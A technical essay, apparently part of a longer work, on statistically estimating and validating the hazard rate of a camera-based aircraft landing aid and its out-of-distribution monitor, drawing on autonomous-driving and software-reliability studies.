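Weighting each kind of scene by its frequency gives a bound of about 10⁻⁴ per approach to a stopped car. Crowded scenes account for 89 percent of this bound, although they make up at most 4.3 percent of scenes and the network's miss rate was slightly lower in them. The bound is high because there were only 67 crowded frames. At the measured miss rates, the formula gives about 10⁻⁷ for crowded scenes and 6 × 10⁻⁷ for ordinary ones.

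The paper's final figure, 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, is a probability per frame, so it can't be compared directly with aviation's hourly rates. Salay and colleagues assume a stopped car at every intersection, with intersections 500 metres apart. At 40 km/h, the moving car meets 80 stopped cars an hour, so the bound is about 8 × 10⁻³ crashes per hour, or one every 125 hours. The calculation is pessimistic because it treats any 14 misses as a crash, even if they are scattered.

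The bound is optimistic because it assumes that misses in different frames are independent. Salay and colleagues accept this assumption for typical cars but not for unusual ones, where a network that misses one frame probably misses them all. A badly reflecting surface, for example, stays with the car throughout the approach, whereas rain might cause errors that come and go from frame to frame. If one stopped car in 1,000 were unusual in this way, the crash probability would be at least 10⁻³ per approach, ten times the bound. Salay and colleagues suggest a separate linking expression for such cars.

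How long each gap in detection lasts can matter more than the fraction of frames missed. *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) tested this in a driving simulator. A self-driving car followed another car to a red light while a random process switched its detection of that car on and off. The tests varied the share of time the car ahead was detected and the average length of each spell, up to 10 seconds. Collisions became rarer as the share rose to about 75 percent, and further increases made no difference. The length of the longest gap had a much stronger effect, and with short enough gaps the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate.

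The result was different in a scenario where a pedestrian crossed the road. Frequent losses of track were dangerous there, even though the software detected the pedestrian in every frame, because it could not estimate the pedestrian's speed. Piazzoni and colleagues also invented the error patterns, so the 75 percent figure does not apply to real detectors. The landing aid's monitor withdraws the guidance at the first alarm, so the quantity to measure is the time from the start of each error to that alarm.

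### Adding up the conditions

A miss rate for whole errors applies only to the condition in which someone measured it. To get a rate for the aircraft, the analyst adds up the conditions:

hazard per approach = Σ P(encounter with *c*) × P(dangerous error | *c*) × P(error missed | dangerous error in *c*)

The conditions must not overlap, or the sum will count some approaches twice. Salay and colleagues handle overlaps by making each combination a separate condition, so fog with low sun behind it would get its own row.

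Suppose the landing aid has three conditions that can mislead it. One is an unexpected fog patch on an approach that began in clear weather. (If the manufacturer designed the aid for fog, the encounter probability would be 1.) Another is glare from a low sun, and the third is a runway with markings missing from the training data. All the numbers are invented:

| Condition | Encounters per approach | Dangerous error, given an encounter | Missed, given a dangerous error | Hazard per approach |
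|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog patch | 2 × 10⁻³ | 0.2 | 0.001 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Low-sun glare | 10⁻² | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Unfamiliar marking | 10⁻⁴ | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Total | | | | 4.05 × 10⁻⁵ |

The total is about 400 times the allowance of 10⁻⁷. Under the FAA's one-hour rule, it is also the rate per flight hour.

Unfamiliar markings account for 99 percent of the hazard but fewer than 1 percent of the encounters, so even a perfect detector of fog and glare would reduce the total by only about 1 percent. The easiest improvement is a list of approved runways, which the manufacturer could give the aid without changing the detector. That would cut the total to 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is still five times the allowance, mostly because of fog.

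The average also doesn't show how unevenly the risk is distributed. An encounter rate of 10⁻⁴ might mean that one airport in the network has the strange marking. On every approach there, the chance of undetected misleading guidance would be 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 percent. Crews would probably report the problem within days, but the calculation doesn't account for any response during the life of the fleet.

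In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) use a similar calculation to estimate a crash rate for self-driving cars, multiplying the rate of perception errors by the probability that the car is in a situation where an error would cause a collision. In 150 hours of drone recordings of German highways, cars were in such situations about 20 percent of the time. They then ran PointPillars on 1.4 hours of driving data from another source and found severe misses in 17 frames, or 12 per hour. Multiplying this rate by 20 percent gives a serious crash about every 0.4 hours. For human drivers on German highways, they calculated one every 130,000 hours.

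Those 17 frames belonged to only three separate misses. Counting misses instead of frames would give a crash every 2.3 hours, and neither method accounts for whether a miss lasted long enough to cause a crash. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that their model gives the same result for one 500-frame miss as for 100 five-frame misses. They chose the detector only to illustrate the method and assumed that every missed car was standing still, so the crash rate does not describe any real vehicle. They also assumed that errors and dangerous situations are independent, which would be wrong if, for example, dense traffic made both more likely.

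The values assumed in such a model can also determine which parts of it appear to matter. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) set the probability of a perception failure between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. Accident risk then depended almost entirely on how often the driving policy, including its safety monitors, failed. What the car did after a perception failure had little effect because these failures were so rare in the model. With a failure rate as high as that of the network Oboril and colleagues tested, the model might give the opposite result.

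### How the test set determines recall

A test set for OOD detection often combines several kinds of unfamiliar image, and the people who build it decide how many of each to include. With the miss rates in the three-condition example, the same monitor would have a recall of 73 percent on a test with equal numbers of fog, glare and marking errors. Its recall would be 99 percent if only one error in 100 involved a marking and the rest were split evenly between fog and glare. In service it would be 97 percent, because markings cause about 3 percent of the dangerous errors.

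The runway study by Dario and colleagues shows the same effect with real detectors. Pooling the results for their OOD monitor in different ways gives very different values for the share of the network's errors that it caught:

| Test images | Network errors caught |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% |
| All five alterations, mildest level | 57% |
| All five alterations, medium level | 81% |
| All five alterations, most severe level | 95% |
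| Frosted blur only, all levels | 37% |
| Random noise only, all levels | 100% |

A developer who tested only severe alterations could report a recall of 95 percent, although at that level the monitor also rejected 91 percent of the correct outputs. If 99 percent of images in service resembled the unaltered ones and 1 percent had a severe alteration, the monitor would catch only 22 percent of the errors, because nearly all of them would occur on images that look normal.

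The severity of a condition matters as much as its kind. The monitor caught far fewer of the network's errors in light fog than in heavy fog, although the network was wrong almost as often in light fog. A single row for fog in the hazard table would therefore hide the more dangerous case, especially at airports where light fog is more common. An analyst should also reject any pooled recall reported without the mix of conditions in which it was measured.

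### Where the encounter rates come from

Salay and colleagues suggest getting rates for rain, visibility and sunlight from weather bureaus, and warn that the figures vary from place to place. For the landing aid, an analyst could use the runway's direction, the sun's position and the flight schedule to calculate how often an airplane lands towards a low sun, then use cloud records to estimate how often the sun is visible. A survey of runways, weighted by traffic, would give the rate for unusual markings.

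An analyst cannot look up the frequency of a condition that nobody has listed. Salay and colleagues add a residual term for unlisted hazards. They suggest basing it on a US catalogue of crash scenarios that covers 99.4 percent of reported light-vehicle crashes, which would leave a residual of 0.6 percent. But the catalogue describes how human drivers crash, and a network can make mistakes that no human would. They do not assign the residual a value in their worked example.

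Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, do put a number on use outside the intended conditions. Their example is a network that recognises stop signs in Germany, with a target of at most 0.002 for the probability that it misses a sign without a warning. They assume that it always fails out of scope, such as after the car crosses into France or the signs get a new design, because nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the scope. Their bound is:

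P(failure without warning) ≤ *t* × (1 − *o* − *d*) + *o*

Here *t* is an upper bound on the failure rate in tests, *o* is the probability of out-of-scope use, and *d* is a lower bound on the share of in-scope failures that a run-time monitor detects. With *o* at 0.0005 and no monitor, *t* can be at most 0.0015. If a monitor catches 85 of about 200 failures in testing, the analyst can claim a *d* of about 0.30 after allowing for statistical uncertainty, which raises the limit on *t* to 0.0021.

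Kläs and colleagues estimate *o* from fleet data and expert judgement, and increase it over time as roads and signs change. For the landing aid, *o* would be far larger than the other terms, since 0.0005 is 5,000 times the allowance of 10⁻⁷. A monitor could reduce *o*, but only if its detection rate for out-of-scope use can be estimated, as it can for a check of the car's satellite position. If half of out-of-scope use happens abroad and the check detects 99 percent of that, it removes 49.5 percent of *o*.

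Kläs and colleagues consider it questionable to claim any such reduction for an OOD detector, though they still recommend these detectors as an unquantified "last line of defense." Developers can measure a detector's false alarm rate because they have data from inside the scope, but they have no representative sample from outside it.

The more recent paper *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) reserves part of the permitted risk for conditions in which detection cannot work. It makes its detection estimate for the other conditions more conservative to allow for correlation between observations, then adds the two parts with a union bound. If the landing aid's designers reserved half of their allowance for conditions in which detection cannot work, they would have to show that those conditions cause a dangerous error on no more than one approach in 20 million.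 The hypothetical fleet of 500 airplanes would make only 15 million approaches before it retired.

### When the monitor fails with the network

Each miss rate in the hazard table has to come from errors this particular network has made, because the monitor may be weakest when the network is wrong.

Many OOD detectors use the network's internal features, the numbers it calculates before producing its answer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that these detectors test whether an input produces unusual features rather than whether the input itself is unusual. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs produce features that look alike, no threshold can separate them.

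The river that Balduzzi and colleagues' landing system mistook for a runway may be an example. If the network made this mistake because the river produced features close to those of a real runway, a detector that relied on the same features would not have flagged the river as unusual.

Training can make this kind of blindness more likely. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a classifier trained on only one kind of image, such as medical scans, discards all information about what kind of image it is given. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) gives the mechanism: training rewards only the features that help tell the classes apart, so nothing in training preserves the others. The detector then cannot pick up a shift in those other features. The effect is milder when the images within each class vary widely. Both papers study classifiers,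 and a network that has to locate a runway may keep more information. Yang, Kar and colleagues restored detection by adding features from a separately trained network, which suggests that a monitor should not depend entirely on the features of the network it checks.

The results of Dario and colleagues are consistent with a weakness shared by the network and its monitor. Their out-of-model-scope monitor, which reads the network's internal values, caught a smaller share of the errors under random noise than on unaltered images. They explain that monitors tied to the model are sensitive to the same disturbances as the model. Multiplying the error rate under heavy noise by the miss rate from unaltered images would give undetected errors on 65 percent of images, but the measured figure was 77 percent.

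Different kinds of monitor can fail more independently of each other. On the unaltered images, the three monitors in the study missed 77, 80 and 80 percent of the errors. If their misses were independent, 49 percent of the errors would have escaped all three, and 52 percent did. However, a test with such high miss rates could not reveal a small blind spot common to all three. A blind spot covering 1 percent of errors would barely change the result, but it would be 100 times the landing aid's target.

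Retraining can also make the monitor less effective, even when it improves the network. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini, 2022) reports this effect in a simulated self-driving car with a learned controller and a separate safety monitor. Some training made the controller safer but the vehicle as a whole less safe.

Suppose, for example, that a landing network makes 1,000 dangerous errors per million approaches and the monitor misses 50 of them. After retraining, the network makes only 200, but they are subtler and the monitor misses 80. The airplane is in more danger because more errors go undetected, even though the network makes fewer of them. An analyst who multiplied the new error rate by the old miss rate of 5 percent would expect 10 missed errors instead of 80.

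A monitor built from data can fail for lack of data, just as the network it monitors can. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) used a second network to estimate the range of true situations that could have produced each output of a car's perception system, and made the car act on the riskiest one. In simulated drives in varied weather, this prevented a safety violation in 33 of 45 scenarios that were unsafe without it, and lengthened the corrected drives by only 2.8 percent. The researchers think the other 12 scenarios may have stayed unsafe because the real errors fell outside the range the second network had learned.

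### The case for and against using the estimate

The best argument for calculating a hazard rate is that the alternatives depend on the same assumptions without stating them. Kläs and colleagues point out that ignoring out-of-scope use makes a system look safer than it is, while ignoring run-time detection could rule out systems that would meet their targets. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) continues in this direction by modelling how often each component fails given the state of the others. It also calls for the uncertainty in each estimate, because reliable components fail too rarely to give much data.

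Rough inputs can still support some conclusions. In the three-condition example, unfamiliar markings contribute 80 times as much hazard as fog and glare together, so they would remain the largest source of hazard even if one of the estimates were wrong by a factor of ten. The sum can also rule out a design if a few well-measured conditions already exceed the allowance, because conditions missing from the list cannot lower the total.

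For the same reason, a low total proves little, since the list of conditions may just be short. The table includes the marking only because somebody thought of it. Without that row, the total would have been 5 × 10⁻⁷, about 80 times too low. The main reason for having an OOD detector is to catch conditions that nobody has thought of, and the estimate is weakest for those conditions.

This objection seems to rule out claiming a numerical benefit from an OOD detector in unlisted conditions. It is much weaker for glare or dirt on a lens, because a team can record real encounters and count the errors that the monitor missed. A defensible calculation would use measured miss rates for the listed conditions and assume that the monitor misses everything else. The calculated hazard rate would then be at least the rate at which the network makes dangerous errors in unlisted conditions. To lower that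 minimum, the designers would have to restrict where the aid operates or add a check that does not use the camera.

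## How much data the numbers need

A monitor that catches all 100 dangerous errors in a test has a measured miss rate of zero, but its true miss rate could easily be 2 percent. A monitor with that rate would catch all 100 errors in 13 percent of such tests. The landing aid's targets are far lower than 2 percent, so the rates its designers can claim depend on how many errors and approaches they have collected.

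### The rule of three

If an event has probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When a test produces no events, the analyst looks for the value of *p* at which a clean result would have had only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

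*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

This is the rule of three, and it gives a 95 percent upper bound on *p*. For 99 percent confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and for 99.99 percent it becomes 9.2. Applied to the landing aid's targets, the rule gives:

| Target | Highest permitted probability | Independent trials needed, with no events |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, safety limit in clear weather | 10⁻³ per approach | 3,000 approaches |
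| False alarms, airline's stricter limit | 7 × 10⁻⁵ per approach | 43,000 approaches |
| Missed dangerous errors in glare, major condition | 10⁻² per error | 300 errors |
| Missed dangerous errors in glare, hazardous condition | 10⁻⁴ per error | 30,000 errors |
| Undetected misleading guidance, tested directly | 10⁻⁷ per approach | 30 million approaches |

The first row requires 150 hours of approach video, which an airline with 1,000 flights a day could record in three days, over 3,000 approaches. The last row would require twice as many approaches as the hypothetical fleet of 500 airplanes makes before it is retired.

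In the running example, testing the monitor separately, instead of the whole hazard, saves flying only if the team seeks out glare. Glare causes a dangerous error on one approach in 1,000, so collecting 30,000 such errors in ordinary service would also take 30 million approaches. If the team flew only into a low sun, it would need 300,000 approaches, because one glare encounter in ten produces a dangerous error. Ten airplanes, each making ten of these approaches a day, would finish in about eight years.

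A monitor also needs a false-alarm rate well below its target to be likely to pass. If its actual rate is 10⁻³ per approach, it has only a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 approaches without a false alarm. At 10⁻⁴, the chance is 74 percent.

Designers can plan a larger test that tolerates a few events. One event raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7, four raise it to 9.2, and nine raise it to 15.7. In the earlier comparison of confirmation rules, the 8-of-12 rule with the higher threshold gave nine false alarms in 10,000 approaches, just inside the budget of ten. The upper bound for that result is about 1.6 × 10⁻³, or 16 per 10,000 approaches, so it does not show that the rule meets the budget. A test of 10,000 approaches would need four or fewer false alarms to show that the rule does.

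Kläs and colleagues work through such a test for their stop-sign network, which may miss at most 0.2 percent of signs, and they require 99.99 percent confidence. To pass on 100,000 images, the network must miss fewer than 149 signs, although a network with a miss rate of exactly 0.2 percent would miss 200 on average. A network that missed none would need only about 4,600 images to pass.

### What counts as a trial

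The *n* in the rule counts independent trials. Neighbouring frames get similar scores, so a video contains far fewer independent trials than frames. At 10 frames per second, 3,000 frames last five minutes, which is less than two approaches. Five clean minutes therefore show little more than that conditions were good on one or two landings.

Whole approaches are a better unit, but those to one runway share the same markings, surroundings and sun direction. Suppose 2 percent of runways, all equally busy, have some feature that sets off a false alarm on every approach. The average false-alarm rate is then 2 percent, or 20 times the budget. If the team picks one runway at random and flies 3,000 approaches to it, it has a 98 percent chance of seeing no alarms, and the rule of three would wrongly give a bound of 10⁻³. Even if the team spreads the approaches over ten randomly chosen runways, it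 has an 82 percent chance of seeing none. Since each runway always gives the same result, the number of trials is the number of runways, and the team would need about 150 of them to detect the problem with 95 percent confidence.

In practice, approaches to one runway are partly alike. Survey statisticians use this approximation for the effective number of trials:

effective trials = total approaches ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

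Here *m* is the number of approaches per runway and ρ is the correlation between the results of two approaches to the same runway. With 3,000 approaches over 30 runways and a ρ of only 0.05, the test has about 500 effective trials, so the bound on the false-alarm rate rises from 10⁻³ to 6 × 10⁻³. The analyst cannot estimate ρ from a test without any alarms and has to get it from another source, such as the alarms that the same recordings would produce at a lower threshold.

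Dangerous encounters cluster as well. Ten airplanes landing into the same sunset are closer to one independent encounter than to ten, and a dirty lens affects every flight an airplane makes until someone cleans it. A cautious analyst would count all approaches that share a runway, an airplane or an evening as one trial unless there is evidence that they behave differently.

The manufacturer can list runways, which it can't do for weather conditions. If it approves the aid for 400 runways, it can test all 400 instead of estimating how many unfamiliar ones cause trouble. It would still have to sample the light and weather at each.

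### The University of Bremen's tests

*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) gives sample sizes for a similar problem, a camera that detects obstacles in front of driverless freight trains. The group, at the University of Bremen, expects to transfer the results to aircraft that taxi, take off and land automatically.

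Their simpler test shows the network *n* images of obstacles and counts how many it misses. The true miss rate may exceed the measured rate *p̂* by a margin of:

margin = 1 ÷ 2*n* + *z* × √(*p̂* × (1 − *p̂*) ÷ *n*)

For 99.9 percent confidence, *z* is 3.09. With a measured miss rate of 4 percent, keeping the margin to 0.1 percentage points takes 367,702 images.

Their design can use a network that misses one obstacle in 25 because it does not rely on that network alone. The train accepts a result only if three modules, each with two channels, agree on it, and otherwise takes the safe option. They calculate that this keeps the hazard rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour at speeds of up to 120 km/h if the channels fail independently.

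Peleska and colleagues think the crucial problem with the simple test is whether its images are independent. The network may process obstacles in much the same way even if they look very different to the person who chose them. Their second test therefore divides images into *equivalence classes*. The network gives every image in a class the same answer, and any image in the class can be gradually changed into any other without altering that answer along the way. Testers then draw random images until every known class has appeared. Working out how many images this takes is the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets someone has to buy to complete a set of cards. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) had suggested this approach in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* because plain sampling needs so many images when errors are rare.

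The worked example uses invented inputs because no public set of real railway obstacles existed. It has ten types of obstacle, with at most two appearing at a time, which makes 55 combinations. Each combination has three classes, giving 165 classes of missed obstacles and 165 of false detections, each with a probability of about 0.00012. Seeing every class at least once takes 52,617 images on average. The researchers use batches of 90,000 images to be safe, and five batches bring the total to 450,000. With that many images, the upper limit for a measured miss rate of 2 percent is about 2.1 percent.

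This method needs more images than the simple test, but it also gives an estimate for classes that nobody has seen. In simulations, an unknown class with a probability of 10⁻⁴ appeared in every batch, while one with a probability of 10⁻⁵ was absent from one batch in five. The researchers conclude that any class missed by the whole test has a probability of at most 10⁻⁵.

The rule of three gives nearly the same answer with less work. If none of 450,000 random images belongs to a new class, the rule puts the combined probability of all unseen classes below 3 ÷ 450,000, or 6.7 × 10⁻⁶. The analysis of the network is still needed to recognise a new class when one appears. Both calculations are valid only if the images are random draws from real operation, and sorting a convenient collection into classes does not make it random. Even if each image stood for a whole approach, 10⁻⁵ would be 100 times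 the landing aid's allowance for undetected misleading guidance. The group planned to try the method next on a trained network and a railway dataset released in 2023.

### Extrapolating from a small sample

Extreme-value theory offers a way to estimate very high scores from moderately high ones. The analyst takes the highest score on each approach, keeps those above some level *u*, and fits a curve called the generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts *y* by which they exceed it:

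P(score > *u* + *y*, given score > *u*) = (1 + ξ*y* ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ measures how spread out the excesses are, and the shape ξ measures how heavy the tail is. As ξ approaches 0, the tail falls off exponentially. A positive ξ means a heavier tail, and a negative ξ means the score has a maximum.

Suppose the team has 500 ordinary approaches, and the highest score exceeds *u* on 25 of them. It wants the threshold that one approach in 1,000 would exceed, which is one in 50 of the approaches that exceed *u*. If the team takes ξ to be 0, it sets the threshold 3.9σ above *u*. But an estimate of ξ from 25 scores is accurate only to within about 0.4. If ξ is really 0.3, the threshold should be 7.4σ above *u*, and the team's threshold gives 3.8 false alarms per 1,000 approaches instead of one.

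More data would narrow that range, but it would not help with the other assumption, that the rarest scores have the same causes as the merely high ones. For example, if the recordings come from clear days, the curve cannot show how far glare would raise the score.

Bayesian analysis can use prior knowledge in place of some of the trials. The analyst starts with a probability distribution for the miss rate, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. A prior that treats every miss rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely gives almost the same result as the rule of three. The analyst needs fewer trials only if the prior already favours low miss rates.

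The result can depend almost entirely on such a prior. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the monitor never misses, and considers all miss rates equally likely otherwise. After the monitor catches 19 errors in a row, the probability that it ever misses falls to 1 in 21, so the analyst is 95 percent sure it is perfect. A colleague also starts at 50 percent, but expects an imperfect monitor to miss one error in 1,000. For the colleague, the same 19 successes reduce the probability that the monitor ever misses only to 49.5 percent. The first analyst's confidence comes mostly from assuming that an imperfect monitor would probably miss a large share of errors.

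Results from an earlier version of the same monitor would make a better prior, as long as the developers have not retrained the network since.

### Simulating the dangerous encounters

A simulator can generate more approaches in glare in an afternoon than an airline flies in a year. *Importance sampling* corrects for glare being more common in simulation than in real flights by weighting each result by the real frequency of its conditions divided by their simulated frequency. If glare occurs on 1 percent of real approaches and 50 percent of simulated ones, each missed error in glare gets a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02. Ten missed errors in 10,000 simulated approaches, all in glare, would count as 0.2 missed errors, or 2 × 10⁻⁵ per approach. If glare had been simulated at its real frequency, the 10,000 approaches would have included only about 100 in glare and probably no missed errors.

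In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) used importance sampling on a neural network that detects runways. They generated images for different glide slope angles and distances to the runway, and recorded whether the network missed the runway. A statistical model predicted the outcome for untried combinations and showed where its predictions were uncertain. The algorithm used this model to choose the next simulations, some in uncertain regions, some along the boundary between success and failure, and some where failure was both likely and relevant to real flights. According to the paper, this gave more accurate estimates of the failure probability with orders of magnitude fewer samples, and engineers were using the method to supplement the FAA certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

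The estimate's accuracy depends on the assumed frequency of each condition. If glare occurs on 3 percent of approaches instead of 1 percent, the figure of 2 × 10⁻⁵ should be 6 × 10⁻⁵. Moss and colleagues also calculate the final probability from the statistical model instead of the network itself, so the result omits any small region of failures missing from the model. Their simulation varies two quantities but not the state of the lens, so running it for longer would never reveal an error caused by dirt.

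Adding artificial fog, blur or glare to real recordings takes less work than building a full simulation, but it assumes that the artificial effect changes both the network's output and the detector's score as the real one would. The runway study by Dario and colleagues showed that the choice of effect also matters a great deal.

Altered copies of the same approach are not independent. A team that makes 300 altered versions of each of 100 approaches has 30,000 test cases, but their runways and backgrounds come from only 100 landings. The team should also check the artificial glare against real glare. If it has 100 independent real errors and the monitor catches them all, the real data support a miss rate of 3 percent or less. The target rate is 300 times lower, and closing that gap depends entirely on how realistic the artificial images are.

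### Recording in service

An airline could install the landing aid, run it on every approach, and record its output without showing it to the pilots. This would give real images in their natural proportions. An airline with 1,000 flights a day would record enough approaches for the false-alarm budget within days, although the approaches should be spread over a year to include every season.

In the running example, dangerous errors would occur about once a day, so collecting 30,000 would take 82 years. To know when an error occurred, the team also has to compare the aid's position with satellite navigation or another accurate source on every approach, because reviewing only the approaches on which the monitor raised an alarm would never reveal a miss.

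The recordings may also differ from real use, because the aid's errors change the flight path only when it is guiding the airplane. A small error could then move the airplane to one side, which changes the next image and perhaps enlarges the error. Finally, developers would have to restart the count whenever they retrained the network.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction sets a threshold from past cases without assuming that the scores follow a particular shape, such as a bell curve. For missed detections, the designers collect *N* past dangerous errors, called calibration cases, and record the highest score the detector reached in time on each. If they set the threshold just below the lowest of these *N* scores, the monitor would have caught all *N* errors.

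The method assumes that the past errors and the next one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The next error then has a chance of 1 in *N* + 1 of scoring lowest of all, and it can escape the monitor only if it does. To guarantee a miss rate of at most α, the designers therefore need:

*N* ≥ 1 ÷ α − 1

Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 5 percent requires at least 19 calibration cases, and guaranteeing one of at most 10⁻⁴ requires at least 9,999. With fewer cases, the guarantee holds only if the threshold is set so that every input raises an alarm.

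The conformal guarantee needs fewer errors than the 30,000 that the rule of three requires because it holds only on average, over all the sets of calibration cases that the designers might have drawn. The aircraft flies with the threshold from one particular set. With 9,999 cases, there is a 37 percent chance that this threshold misses more than one error in 10,000, and a 5 percent chance that it misses more than three. To be 95 percent confident that the threshold they install misses no more than one error in 10,000, the designers still need about 30,000 cases.

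Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, applied the method to test flights, in which pilots fly aircraft whose behaviour is not fully known. They simulated a manoeuvre in which the pilot commands the rudder one way and then the other, for a second each. A run became unsafe if the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g. They varied the aircraft's characteristics at random until they had 50 unsafe runs. Their monitor predicts the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead and checks whether the prediction is closer to the unsafe examples or the safe ones.

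They repeated this with ten datasets and tested on 500 runs. The share of unsafe runs without a timely alert stayed below the limit they had set, as the theory predicts. A simpler monitor that used only the predicted sideways acceleration raised no more false alarms on safe runs, but it requires knowing in advance which quantity makes a flight unsafe.

With 50 unsafe runs, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1 in 51, or about 2 percent, which is nearly 200 times the landing aid's target. The warning time of 0.25 seconds is also much shorter than the 3 seconds assumed for the landing aid's pilots.

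The guarantee holds only if the real aircraft is, in effect, another random draw from the simulated range. Feldman and colleagues use a simple linear model of flight, and an aircraft that behaves in ways the model leaves out is not exchangeable with the simulated ones. New conditions also break the guarantee for the landing aid. If the aid was calibrated on errors from glare and fog, the guarantee covers future glare and fog in the same proportions, but not a runway marking that was absent from the calibration cases.

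Conformal prediction suits false alarms better, because ordinary approaches are plentiful. The designers could set the threshold from the highest score on each of 999 ordinary approaches and get an average false-alarm rate of at most 10⁻³ per approach. They would have to use whole approaches, because the frames of one approach are not exchangeable with those of the next. The guarantee would no longer hold if the airline added routes with different scenery.

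### Butler and Finelli's argument

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center made a general case against demonstrating very low failure rates by testing. Like Pai, they accept that software can have a failure probability, but they argue that nobody can measure a sufficiently low one.

A system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a 10-hour mission has an average time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours. Observing one failure would take an average of about 1.1 million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. If the system handles 10 inputs per second, as the landing aid does, it can fail on at most 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ of them.

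Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to test whether developers could show the same thing faster by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. One program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

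Faster testing would help a system that rarely receives an input. If the system gets one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the test lasts 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli set this case aside because flight control systems handle at least ten inputs a second.

The landing aid differs from their example because testing a camera system is limited by how many independent approaches can be recorded. Testing the hazard directly would take 30 million approaches, or 1.5 million hours of video. A thousand computers, each processing video at ten times normal speed, could get through it in about a week, but faster computers cannot supply more independent approaches.

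The usual engineering answer is redundancy. Two checks that each miss one error in 10,000 would together miss one in 100 million, if they fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can establish independence at such low rates, because testing for joint failures takes as long as testing the combined system directly. The Bremen group's train also depends on this assumption. Its tests are feasible because each network may be wrong 4 percent of the time, but the rest of the required reliability has to come from the channels failing independently.

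Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, partly disagrees in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, arguing that quantifying software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. If standards leave it out for that reason, developers who only follow the standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability levels anyone can scientifically justify are relatively modest.

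These positions are compatible, and the landing aid's targets divide fairly clearly by whether they can be tested. A false-alarm rate of 10⁻³ is high enough to test, and so is a miss rate of 1 in 100, which would be sufficient if the hazard were a major condition. Testing a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 is possible in principle but would take years of deliberately flying into the sun. The hazard rate of 10⁻⁷ is too low to test directly, so the analyst can only calculate it from other numbers, and any mistake about how the causes are related carries over into the result.

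### When data cannot validate an assumption

In its guidance, the FAA expects that applicants will lack data for some assumptions in a safety analysis. It asks them to identify and justify their assumptions, data and methods. They can validate an assumption with experience of identical or similar systems if they allow for differences in design, use and environment. The clean record of an earlier version of the landing aid with a different camera would therefore provide some evidence, but it could not be counted in full.

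The FAA wants extra conservatism where nobody can validate a critical assumption. A conservative analysis would use the upper bound on the miss rate instead of the measured value. If the detector catches all of 100 independent glare errors, the bound is 3 percent. Glare then causes undetected misleading guidance on up to 10⁻³ × 0.03 = 3 × 10⁻⁵ of approaches, which is 300 times the allowance for a hazardous condition.

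The designers could respond by changing the design or its permitted use. They might prohibit the aid on approaches towards a low sun, which would remove most of the glare. They might also limit it to conditions in which the pilots can see the runway well enough for the hazard to count as major. Under that limit, the allowance would be 10⁻⁵, and catching 300 errors out of 300 would be enough to meet it.

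When a new system lacks adequate data, the FAA also allows applicants to start with a conservative analysis and collect the missing data through normal in-service follow-up. Its example is a longer interval between system checks. The landing aid might enter service with the low-sun restriction while it records low-sun approaches in the background. The manufacturer could ask to relax the restriction once the data support it.

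Instead of using a conservative estimate, the analyst can show that the conclusion does not depend on the uncertain number. Suppose the designers add a comparison with satellite navigation that misses at most one dangerous error in 10,000. Even if the OOD monitor missed every error in glare, the hazard from glare would be at most 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per approach. That could use the entire allowance, so a real design would need some margin for other causes. But the analyst would no longer need 30,000 glare errors to prove how good the OOD monitor is. The analyst would instead need evidence that the satellite check is reliable and independent of the camera, and could draw on satellite receivers' explicit error models and long service record.
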